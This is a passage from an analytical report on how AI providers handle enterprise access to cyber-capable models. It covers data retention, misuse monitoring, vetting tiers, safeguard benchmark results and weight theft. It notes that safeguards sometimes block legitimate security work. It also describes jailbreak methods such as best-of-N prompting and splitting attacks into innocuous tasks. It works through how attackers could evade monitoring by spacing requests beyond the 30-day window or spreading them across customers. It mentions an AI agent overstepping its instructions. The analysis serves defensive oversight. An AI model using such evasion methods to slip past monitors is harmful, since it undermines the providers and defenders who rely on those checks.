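Confidential computing reduces this problem if the weights are readable only inside checked hardware, because a thief who copies the disk gets an encrypted file. The LessWrong essay lists weight protection as one benefit of private AI clouds. For a developer, this may be a better reason to adopt the technology than customers' privacy.

Isolation also slows down safety work. After Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier and could put it in front of the models it runs itself. An air-gapped site would keep the old classifier until someone carried in an update. The developer also couldn't suspend users at the site or see its traffic, so it wouldn't notice that someone there was probing the model, or that the same person was trying similar requests through accounts elsewhere.

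Some customers would count that last point as an advantage. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the night of 12 June, every customer lost them. A copy running on a disconnected site would have kept working, whatever the government's order required. This protects a power company from losing its model overnight, but it also prevents the developer from withdrawing a model that turns out to be dangerous.

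For most businesses, the shared service that retains data briefly or not at all is probably the better choice, because it gets new models and safeguards first. Isolation makes more sense where the law forbids sending the data out, or where losing access would be dangerous. For the models best at hacking, a disconnected copy in a customer's building seems hard to justify unless the customer can guard it about as well as the developer would.

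### Who asks for a separate stack?

Most of the demand seems to come from customers. OpenAI says its zero-retention plans are a response to requests for predictability from companies that handle health data, financial records and proprietary research. Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards after customers objected to its June retention rule. According to Metz, it worked with more than 100 customers, including investment banks and law firms.

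There is little evidence that providers force customers onto separate stacks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules for their cyber programmes set conditions on logins, keys, networks and devices, but don't require a business to move to hardware of its own. The closest case is probably Fable 5 on Bedrock in June, when Anthropic made access conditional on a change to how Amazon handled customers' data. But that change made the deployment less isolated from Anthropic.

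Anthropic does require a smaller kind of separation. Customers may not use the cyber programme in a default workspace, and Anthropic advises a company with several tiers to keep each in its own workspace, role or cloud account. A company that also serves its own clients with Claude must keep that traffic out of the approved workspace unless Anthropic has approved the service. These measures divide an account on a shared service, so they do not move the model, the hardware or the monitoring.

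A provider could go further and put all approved testers on one separate system. It could then monitor the least restricted models more closely, and a configuration error on that system would not loosen the safeguards for everyone else. But the provider would need another set of machines and would have another copy of the weights to guard. A workspace setting achieves much of the same separation at almost no cost, which may be why providers have so far preferred it.

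## How can a provider look for misuse in data it has promised not to keep?

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider promises to delete each prompt and response once the model has answered. This keeps a business's data out of the provider's files without separate hardware, but it also removes the record the provider would search for signs of misuse. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about how to deal with that problem.

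### Harm spread over many requests

Under ZDR, the provider can still run its classifiers on each request before deleting it. This may catch someone who asks outright for ransomware, but it works less well when someone splits the job across conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. A person asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either question could also come from a system administrator doing routine work.

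In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. The group broke the work into small technical tasks and told Claude that it was helping with legitimate security testing, so many of the requests looked harmless when read alone. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a later operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

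Some attacks on the safeguards are also visible only when many requests are viewed together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. A misunderstanding could explain a single refused prompt but is an unlikely explanation for several hundred near-copies.

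Weak clues can add up, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are 1 to 10,000, and that attackers are 1.5 times as likely as innocent users to ask a certain question. Seeing that question multiplies the odds by 1.5, but 1.5 to 10,000 is still far too low to act on. Twenty independent clues of the same strength multiply the original odds by 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300. That raises them to about 0.33 to 1, a probability of about 25%.

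| Independent clues seen together | Odds multiplied by | Probability of an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.015% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.08% |
| 10 | 58 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 3,300 | 25% |
| 30 | 190,000 | 95% |

Clues are independent if one clue doesn't make the next more likely among innocent users, and the same is true among attackers. Real clues often aren't independent. A penetration tester asks suspicious questions all day for work, so the twentieth adds little evidence beyond the first few. If twenty clues carried only as much information as five independent ones, the probability would be 0.08%.

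The calculation also leaves out evidence of innocence. An attacker can hide twenty questions among a thousand ordinary ones, and a bank whose programs all share one API key will produce twenty unusual questions by chance. A monitoring system therefore has to work out which requests belong together before it adds up the evidence.

A provider could in principle look for misuse without keeping any text, by storing a suspicion score for each request. Anthropic already has some of the data for this, because it keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for ZDR customers. But a score can't show that a question about a software flaw and a later question about remote access concerned the same company. And without the text, the provider can't reread old traffic after it learns of a new method of attack. These seem to be the best reasons for storing the text itself, at least for a while.

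### What zero retention leaves out

Anthropic's *API and data retention* now calls the original arrangement Legacy ZDR. Under it, Anthropic may still keep the text of a session for up to two years if its automated systems flag the session, and it keeps data when the law requires it. OpenAI makes an exception for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it retains because US law requires it to report them.

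The agreement also doesn't cover some features. If a ZDR customer uses Anthropic's code execution tool, Anthropic may keep data from the session for up to 30 days, and the customer can't rely on the API to block the request. A developer who turns on one of these features could therefore leave company data with Anthropic without anyone noticing.

Companies that handle US health records have a separate option based on HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Under this option, Anthropic may keep data but must protect it with encryption, access controls and audit logs. The API blocks most features that these customers' agreement with Anthropic doesn't cover.

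### The 30-day rule and the objections

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that by 2 April 2026 the company had finished an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. The company's 30-day retention rule for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 took effect on 9 June, and it now covers the 5.1 and 5.2 versions too. A customer with ZDR could keep ZDR for other models and turn on retention in a single workspace.

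By default, no Anthropic staff could read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

Even with these limits, many regulated firms could not use the models, though they understood the security argument, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Letting Anthropic hold their data meant notifying their own customers, reworking contracts and satisfying internal storage rules. The firms accepted that someone should review suspicious traffic, but many must follow rules on who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers did not qualify.

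Teams that accepted the terms and changed their Amazon Bedrock settings to allow data sharing initially had the models for only three days before the US export order of 12 June. InfoQ (2026) advised them to change the settings back.

In August, Anthropic wrote in a risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still considered retention essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR and previewed a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, and that the *Wall Street Journal* saw the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

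Anthropic announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. It kept the 30-day rule but let customers hold the data themselves. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that Salesforce, Stripe and the investment firm Bridgewater evaluated the system privately before Anthropic opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November.

Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* connects the change to OpenAI's move, and competition probably sped it up. EFS came 13 days after OpenAI's preview, but Anthropic had already started work on it. Anthropic developed the design with customers, and Metz notes that Bloomberg had reported in August that the system was in development.

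Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until EFS was ready. On Bedrock, AWS allows this until 31 December 2026. For about three months, Anthropic sold these customers its strongest generally available models without the record it had called essential. It may have judged that companies it knew well were unlikely to attack anyone. That is a fair assumption, but someone who stole one of their API keys could still use the models for an attack.

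### How the two systems work

Suppose a bank buys Claude directly from Anthropic, keeps its files with Amazon and turns on all of EFS:

1. The bank's program sends a prompt. Anthropic's ordinary safeguards check that single exchange, and the model answers.
2. Anthropic transfers the prompt and the response to storage in the bank's own Amazon account, then promptly deletes its temporary copy. It calls the transferred material Sealed Safety Data.
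3. The bank keeps this data for 30 days. It holds the encryption key, decides who may open the files and logs each access.
4. Automated software scans the stored traffic for patterns of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or signs that someone has stolen a credential.
5. If the software finds such a pattern, it creates a Safety Case. This is a short report with the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the suspicious transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses.
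6. The bank's security team looks up those transcripts in its own storage, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic.

The scanner has to read the text, so the bank must let it use the key, although staff at Anthropic and Amazon can't.

On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays within its systems. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are each optional, so a supplier that advertises EFS may not have adopted all of them.

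Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company to store and move the data. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that he expects this cost to be immaterial. The lost features may matter more. Under EFS, Anthropic refuses new batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests for later processing, and its hosted agent service doesn't run. A customer that uses its own key also loses structured outputs, which force an answer into a fixed format, on the models that the 30-day rule covers.

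Private Safety Processing works in much the same way. The customer keeps the content on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with a key the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. When the system finds a risk, the customer gets a full alert and OpenAI gets only the risk's category and severity.

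| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | Customer's cloud storage, for 30 days | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's in a planned version |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer |
| What scans it | Automated software, which the cloud company runs on some routes | OpenAI's automated systems |
| What the customer receives | A Safety Case with transcript IDs | A full alert |
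| What the provider receives | An alert and metadata, without content | Category and severity |
| Who acts | Customer investigates and reports back | OpenAI decides on enforcement; customer can appeal |

The column for Anthropic assumes a customer that has chosen all the optional parts.

OpenAI planned to begin its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but it is unclear whether it has done either. The Next Web points out that without the paper, outsiders can't check the claim that software traces patterns while nobody at OpenAI reads the text. Tetali argues that encryption, confidential computing and hardware attestation can provide stronger, more auditable guarantees than a written policy. OpenAI is testing confidential computing in Private Inference, but its August description of Private Safety Processing doesn't explain how a customer could verify the scanner.

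Anthropic's documents also leave unclear whether it can keep flagged sessions under EFS. The company says it keeps no copy after transferring the data to the customer. Yet its general retention rules still allow it to keep flagged sessions for up to two years "even with ZDR", and they make no exception for EFS. The clause may be left over from the older arrangement, but a bank's lawyers would want the contract to settle the point.

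Customers also take on a new risk, because they hold a 30-day archive that didn't exist under the original ZDR. An intruder in the bank's cloud account may be able to read a month of its prompts. A bank that already keeps its own logs takes on little extra risk, but a law firm that wanted no record may still prefer a less capable model under Legacy ZDR.

### Who learns of an alert?

In September, Anthropic wrote that flags would go directly to customers, whose own people would "take it from there". Help Net Security concluded that nobody at Anthropic would read the flags. But in November, Turow said Anthropic would also get an alert, though it couldn't open the related data.

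The two accounts are compatible if the customer receives a report that points to particular transcripts and Anthropic receives a separate notice that something happened. This fits Abdullahi's description, in which Anthropic gets monitoring metadata but no prompts or responses. It also fits the September announcement, which ruled out any need for human review by Anthropic, because someone who reads a notice without the transcript is not reviewing the conversation.

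The second message makes the design considerably stronger because it lets Anthropic at least ask what the customer found. Otherwise, a customer could ignore every flag without Anthropic ever knowing. Turow said the customer decides how to respond, which leaves open what Anthropic would do if the customer did nothing.

AWS has a clearer rule for Bedrock. AWS may email the customer for information when its abuse detection identifies a possible violation, and may suspend the account if nobody answers. The email goes to the address on the AWS account, so a company should make sure someone reads that mailbox.

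### Alarms that the provider can't inspect

Attackers are rare, so even a good scanner will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose again that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker. A scanner that catches every attacker and wrongly flags one innocent account in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms for each real one. A person has to separate the real alarms from the false ones. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers are useful for this, and EFS gives the work to the customer's staff.

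That may be an improvement for a large bank, whose investigators know when a team is running an authorised test, while Anthropic's reviewers would have had to guess. But a small software company may have nobody to read the alerts at night, and if its key is stolen on a Friday, an accurate Safety Case could go unread until Monday.

OpenAI's version creates difficulties for both the company and its customers. OpenAI decides whether to enforce its rules after seeing little more than a category and a severity. A security firm that it suspends by mistake may have to reveal a client's secrets to win its appeal. OpenAI says customers can investigate in their own systems and choose what to share. The Indian Express noted that the company had given few other details about false positives.

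Providers also lose a way to improve their scanners, because a reviewer who reads a false alarm can see what triggered it. Under EFS, Anthropic depends on the customer to report back, and it doesn't use the stored data to train its classifiers. Customers who are tired of false alarms may not write careful reports.

Neither company published a detection rate or a false-alarm rate when it announced its system, and the reports on Anthropic's November beta don't include them either. The endorsements in Anthropic's announcement come from customers who helped design EFS or wanted to use it, and they mostly praise the control it gives them over their data. These endorsements are good evidence that regulated firms will accept the arrangement, but not that it catches attackers.

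Anthropic could test this without reading anyone's data. It could have a red team spread a simulated attack over several weeks of traffic in a willing customer's account, then publish how often the scanner detected the attack and how many false alarms it raised in the same period.

### When the customer is the attacker

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A hospital wants to know if a thief is using its key, and a bank wants to know if an employee is misusing its account. The same is true when an AI agent goes beyond its instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database to finish a task. METR's stolen key went unnoticed for three weeks, and an alert about unusual traffic might have revealed the theft much sooner.

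A customer that is itself running the attack, such as a front company, learns from a Safety Case which transcripts looked suspicious and can change its methods. It can also tell Anthropic that the traffic was an authorised test, and Anthropic can't open the transcripts to check. Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers could have read the flagged text.

A similar problem arises inside an honest company if the thief has taken over an administrator's account. The thief may then be able to read the alerts, or close the cases before anyone else sees them. Sending a copy of each alert to a separate security system would help. EFS supports this by letting customers feed the cases into the software their security teams use to collect warnings.

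Both providers have some protection against dishonest customers. They restrict their systems to eligible organisations, so a newly registered front company may not qualify. OpenAI can act on the category and severity alone, whatever the customer claims. Anthropic's notice also allows it to see that a customer has explained away, say, nine serious cases in a month. Neither company would have the text to prove its suspicion, but either could stop selling to the customer without proof.

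### Patterns across several customers

A patient group of attackers could split an attack among accounts, some of them stolen, at several companies. When Anthropic held all the data, it could in principle compare these accounts. That is much harder once each company stores its own traffic under its own key. In the invented calculation, an attacker who spreads twenty clues evenly over four customers leaves five with each, and the probability for each customer is only 0.08%. No scanner would raise an alert, so Anthropic would have no notices to compare either.

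Both companies say they want to catch this kind of coordination. Anthropic describes EFS as monitoring "across time and accounts", and OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks it is trying to detect. But one customer can have many accounts, so neither phrase makes clear whether the software compares the traffic of different customers. Cloud companies that run the safeguards might be able to make that comparison within their own platforms, but they couldn't see the part of an attack that went through a competitor.

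Each customer's scanner could share something less revealing than the text, such as a coded fingerprint of each target's network address. Matching fingerprints could then show that the same small power company appears in two customers' traffic. But the fingerprints would leak a little about what each customer is working on, and banks that fought to keep their prompts private might object to that too.

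### How far back does the software look?

Anthropic wrote in September that EFS analyses a "rolling window" of traffic, but didn't say how long the window is. Help Net Security pointed out that the length matters for working out what an attacker could hide by spacing out requests. It also noted that Anthropic had argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without explaining why that should be 30 days.

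In the November account, Turow also described "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data, which could mean that each scan takes 15 minutes or that it covers 15 minutes of traffic. In the first case, a scan might compare data from the whole month. In the second, it would miss most of the slow attacks that Anthropic gave as its reason for keeping data, unless the software carried its earlier findings forward.

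One argument for keeping the exact window secret is that attackers could learn from a published figure how long to wait. Anthropic withholds some details of its safeguards for that reason. It could still give the figure privately to customers and outside evaluators, who need it to judge the system.

The 30-day limit is public, so attackers can plan around it. If an attacker's twenty clues arrive evenly over 60 days, the store never holds more than about ten of them, which lowers the probability in the invented calculation from 25% to 0.6%. Waiting is risky for the attacker, because the victim may fix the flaw or change a stolen password in the meantime. But a group that takes one step every five weeks would never have two steps on file at once.

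## Do access controls reduce misuse?

Providers hope that vetting, secure logins and monitoring will together reduce the number of successful attacks. For this to work, safeguards must loosen only for customers in the right tier, vetting must put trustworthy people in that tier, and attackers who are shut out must do less damage than they would have with access. A provider can test the first condition in a laboratory, but the other two depend on what people do outside it.

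### Do the safeguards respond to the tier?

When Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program in October 2026, it published a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench. This benchmark measures whether a model can plan and carry out a cyber operation with several stages under realistic constraints. Anthropic set the safeguards as they would be for each kind of customer and gave the model five attempts at each of 10 challenges. Help Net Security reported these results:

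| Safeguards set for | Trials blocked, out of 50 | Trials that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No programme access | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The safeguards clearly differ by access tier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 67.6% of trials without safeguards. That is nearly the same as the 68% under Red Team Access, so the 16 failures under that tier came from the model's own limits rather than the safeguards.

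Fifty trials can't rule out occasional failures. If the trials were independent, a safeguard that missed up to about 6% of attempts could still plausibly have blocked all 50. But the five attempts at each challenge were probably similar. If they always ended the same way, Anthropic had in effect only 10 observations, and the figure would be about 26%. The purpose of the prompts also seems to have been fairly obvious, since the safeguards stopped every trial at the first prompt. By contrast, the group that used Claude for spying in 2025 disguised its work as small, harmless-looking tasks.

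The four successes under Defense Access matter because that tier isn't meant for attacks. If every attempt had the same 8% chance, someone who tried ten times would have about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. But all four may have come from one challenge that looked like defensive work. A customer who is blocked nine times in a row also gives Anthropic a reason to investigate.

Red Team Access still has live blocks on some actions, such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. None of them stopped a trial, so the benchmark provides no evidence that they work.

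The trials also did not test the vetting. Anthropic picked the tier for each trial by changing a setting, so nobody had to apply, prove a testing record or log in. A criminal with a stolen Red Team account would presumably have got the same 34 successes. Anthropic said the results gave it confidence that it could safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders, but that also requires the people in the higher tiers to be defenders. The jump from 0 to 34 successes mainly shows how much safety depends on vetting those people correctly.

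### Does the vetting admit the right people?

The best-known failure of restricted access began on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online chat had been using the model since that day and still had access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that this person's access helped the group get in.

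*Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the group's members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They said they only wanted to explore unreleased models, and Bloomberg reported that they hadn't used Mythos for cyberattacks. The demonstration is good evidence that they had access, but the evidence for how they used it is largely their own account.

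Anthropic confirmed much less, saying it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that the company had detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had cut off the access or whether the group had used the model's offensive abilities. There seems to be no public account of how the inquiry ended.

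Anthropic hasn't said how it learned of the group, but it said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it found out from journalists and not from its own monitoring. If so, its monitoring failed to detect two weeks of use of its most closely guarded model.

The group got in through a supplier, so checks on customers such as Apple or JPMorganChase would not have stopped it. The incident doesn't show that Anthropic chose the wrong customers for Project Glasswing. But a provider that restricts a model has to control access for everyone who can reach it, including contractors who never submit an application.

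David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Anthropic has since set seat limits, which should help. Glasswing had about 200 members by June, according to SC Media. If the limit of 25 users for Specialized Access applies to all of them, they can have at most about 5,000 users, which is still a lot of people for a provider to trust.

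Lindner also thought that if a random online group could get in, China already had. The evidence for that is thin. In June, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one unnamed person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Fortune (2026) relayed that it was unclear what evidence the government had and that, according to Anthropic, the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

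An outsider would need more information to judge the vetting itself, such as how many approved customers later broke the rules. Neither Help Net Security nor ETV Bharat gives a number for refused applicants, removed members or failed audits in its account of the October expansion, though both give detailed counts of software flaws. OpenAI removed some Daybreak members after a fault in its verification. This shows that people can get through without a proper check, but not how many of them meant harm.

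A count of the customers a provider removed would be hard to interpret. Ten removals in a year might reflect poor vetting or good monitoring, and none might mean that every customer followed the rules or that nobody checked.

### Could a blocked attacker use another model?

Blocking criminals from one model does little to reduce misuse if they can get the same help from another. More than 100 security specialists made a version of this argument in a June 2026 open letter asking the US government to lift its order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter had 54 signatories at first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, and leaders from companies such as Adobe and Nvidia signed later.

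The signatories wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits and training, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Winnipeg Free Press. Providers can't vet the users of open-source models because anyone can download them.

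The people who objected to the government ban use these tools at work, so their view carries weight. However, they also wanted the models back, and the story mentions their experience with other models but no side-by-side test. Their argument also applies to Anthropic's vetting, because a criminal whom Anthropic turns away can try the same alternatives as a defender whom the government cuts off.

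Other evidence on substitutes is mixed. The Chinese security company 360 announced in June that two of its tools had caught up with Mythos, according to Libertatea's *Anthropic acuză Alibaba că a copiat modelul său Claude*, but a company's claim about its own products is weak evidence. Anthropic tested eight other models on the one exploit in Amazon's report, and all eight reproduced it. But Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 was better than earlier Opus models at finding flaws and substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Substitutes may therefore be fairly good at finding flaws but worse at writing the attack, which is the part a criminal needs most.

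Blocking attackers from a model prevents more misuse the weaker their best alternative is. Suppose criminals attempt 100 attacks, and 68 would succeed using Opus 5.5 without safeguards. That is the benchmark's success rate, and the rate for real attacks may differ. Suppose also that the criminals are blocked from Opus and all switch to another model. The block prevents 8 successful attacks if 60 succeed with the substitute, and 58 if only 10 do. Some criminals may give up instead of switching, in which case the block would prevent more.

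The gap also changes over time. Anthropic wrote on 2 June 2026 that it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards. It therefore conceded that substitutes would arrive, but argued that a delay would give defenders valuable time to find and fix flaws first. The forecast implies a head start of about 8 to 14 months from the April announcement, and the 8-month mark had just passed by early December. The letter's signatories would presumably say that the head start was much smaller from the beginning.

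A delay helps only if defenders repair their systems before it ends, and it mainly helps those who have the model. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the true number is 200,000, Glasswing's members were roughly one in a thousand of them. Many members maintain software that millions of others use, so their fixes spread further than that ratio suggests, but users such as small hospitals still have to install them.

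### What defenders found, and how much they fixed

Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026. Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Of the total, more than 33,000 were rated high or critical severity.

These figures come from only 33 survey reports. The organisations categorised their findings differently, and fewer than half said how many flaws they had patched. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater. For the partners' total to be that high, the roughly 167 members that sent no report would need to have found, on average, about four-fifths as many flaws as those that did. That seems optimistic, because organisations with impressive results have more reason to respond, and many members joined only in June.

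Some of the benefit is easy to see. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. According to The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*, US intelligence agencies tested the model on classified systems, and it found vulnerabilities in some of them within hours. An official cautioned that this doesn't mean the model could exploit the flaws that quickly.

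According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, members had released just over 9,300 patches, equivalent to about 7% of the flaws in the survey and scans. The real share is probably higher, since most respondents gave no patch count and many repairs were still under way.

Results for open-source software look worse. On 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked "fixed". *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, calls this a "staggering failure". In the eight weeks before 2 November, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes.

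Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is somewhat unfair, because no outside expert had yet reviewed most of the findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. A better comparison is with the about 5,100 entries marked as disclosed, meaning someone has told the software's maintainers. Maintainers had fixed roughly 4% of those. The number of fixes may be too low, because Anthropic updates the list only occasionally and VulnCheck found 442 published vulnerabilities that it could trace to the company.

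By VulnCheck's count, attackers had exploited two of those 442 flaws. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the number could also be low because defenders found and fixed flaws before criminals learned of them.

Some maintainers also dispute the quality of the reports. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free scans, which leave more of the checking to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. One project's results don't disprove the 94% confirmation rate from outside reviewers, but they suggest that a finding can pass review and still not matter much to the people who have to fix it. Volunteers also spend time on rejected reports that they could have spent on real flaws.

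Jeff Williams, who founded the software security organisation OWASP, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations* that AI finds flaws on an industrial scale, while most organisations "still remediate at human speed". When Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission, a programme to help defenders, on 8 October, it acknowledged that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

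This weakens the argument for delay but doesn't defeat it. A six-month delay may still be valuable if partners use it to fix their most dangerous flaws, even if thousands of minor ones remain. The published totals don't show how many of the 33,000 serious flaws have been repaired. But finding a flaw protects no one until it is patched, and if other models can discover the same flaws by next summer, criminals will find many of them still open.

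### Legitimate work that the safeguards block

CyScenarioBench can also give an idea of how much safeguards hinder honest users. A penetration tester without programme access would face the same 50 blocks as a criminal. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its generally available models as conservative and says they block most cyber work. The company says it is still trying to block fewer harmless requests in secure coding.

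Anthropic blocks some harmless requests deliberately, to leave a safety margin around harmful ones. Anyone can still use the public models to review code, patch known problems, look for flaws in source code they own and sort security alerts. Customers may need programme access to confirm that a flaw is exploitable or to run an authorised penetration test.

Anthropic has moved the boundary at least once, letting customers at every access level search source code for vulnerabilities from Claude Opus 5 on. The safeguards continued to block this search when the user had only the compiled program. This distinction is sensible because a program's owner usually has its source code and an attacker often doesn't. But it also stops a hospital's security team from using Claude to examine a medical device whose manufacturer keeps the source code secret.

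Some blocked users are approved quickly. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, under an earlier version of the programme. This one case doesn't show how many others waited for weeks, gave up or switched to a competitor's model. A check that takes a few hours is convenient for honest researchers but probably isn't very thorough.

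Those without approved access may also lose business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models is now a competitive advantage in security, like talent and data, and that AI companies help decide who has it. Lindner expects smaller companies to struggle most to keep up with attackers who use AI. These companies are also the least likely to have the accreditations that make approval easy.

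Large defenders can lose access too. The *New York Times* reported in June that the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos during the dispute between Anthropic and the government, shortly after the tests on classified systems. The cause was a political conflict rather than vetting, but the agency still lost a tool that had just proved useful.

### What data would settle the matter?

A provider could test its vetting by hiring people to apply with false identities or invented testing records, then publishing how many were approved. It could also audit a random sample of approved customers each year and compare their rate of serious violations with that of ordinary customers. Unlike counts of removals, a random sample would include customers who had given no cause for suspicion.

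To study whether attackers can substitute other models for restricted ones, an independent evaluator could run the same attack tasks every few months on the restricted models with safeguards turned off and on the best models that anyone can use. The difference in results would show how far ahead the restricted models are and how fast that lead shrinks. Investigators of real attacks could also record which model the attackers used and whether another provider had blocked them first.

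The most useful measure of the benefit to defenders would be the time from finding a serious flaw to installing the fix on the machines that need it. Glasswing's growth offers a rough experiment, because one group of organisations got Mythos in April and another in June. If early access helps, the first group should have suffered fewer break-ins through its own software in the following months than similar organisations in the second. The groups got access only eight weeks apart, and Anthropic didn't pick them at random, so only a large effect would be visible.

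False blocks are probably the easiest to measure. Outside specialists could review a random sample of blocked requests, with the customers' permission, and judge how many came from legitimate work. Anthropic and OpenAI could start most of these studies with records they already have. Those records can't fully show which models attackers choose, because a criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no logs with any provider.

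## Do access controls stop a model from being stolen or copied?

A criminal shut out of a restricted model may settle for a weaker one, but a stolen or copied version of the restricted model would be a better substitute. Someone could steal the weights, work out parts of the model from its outputs, or train another model on its answers. Providers' conditions for business customers affect each method differently.

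### Theft of the weights

An API customer receives the model's text output but never its weights, so a thief who takes over the customer's account can use the model but can't take the weights. The online group that got into Claude Mythos Preview in April also seems to have had only the use of the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes the group using it regularly and doesn't describe them having a copy.

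Weights are worth stealing because they contain the results of expensive training. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

RAND identified 38 ways attackers might get at a model's weights. Most involve the provider's own staff, software, suppliers or buildings, as when someone bribes an engineer or exploits a flaw in the company's network. A customer's MFA doesn't prevent these. An attack could come through the API if a flaw in the serving software let a prompt run an attacker's code on the provider's computer. An identity check might discourage someone from trying this under their own name, but only the provider can fix the flaw.

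The provider's login rules for its own staff matter for preventing theft. RAND recommends hardware security keys for sensitive work with the weights, even at the second-lowest of its five security levels. Anthropic's plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page, went further. An employee who needed the weights would have to confirm the request on a hardware device, give a reason and get approval for temporary access. Anthropic also planned to place fake weights on its systems as traps for intruders. Any cloud company or separate environment that holds a copy of the weights needs comparable protection.

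### Five levels of security

RAND defined its levels by the attackers that a system at each level could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who pick no particular target | Ordinary MFA, access logs | Not specified |
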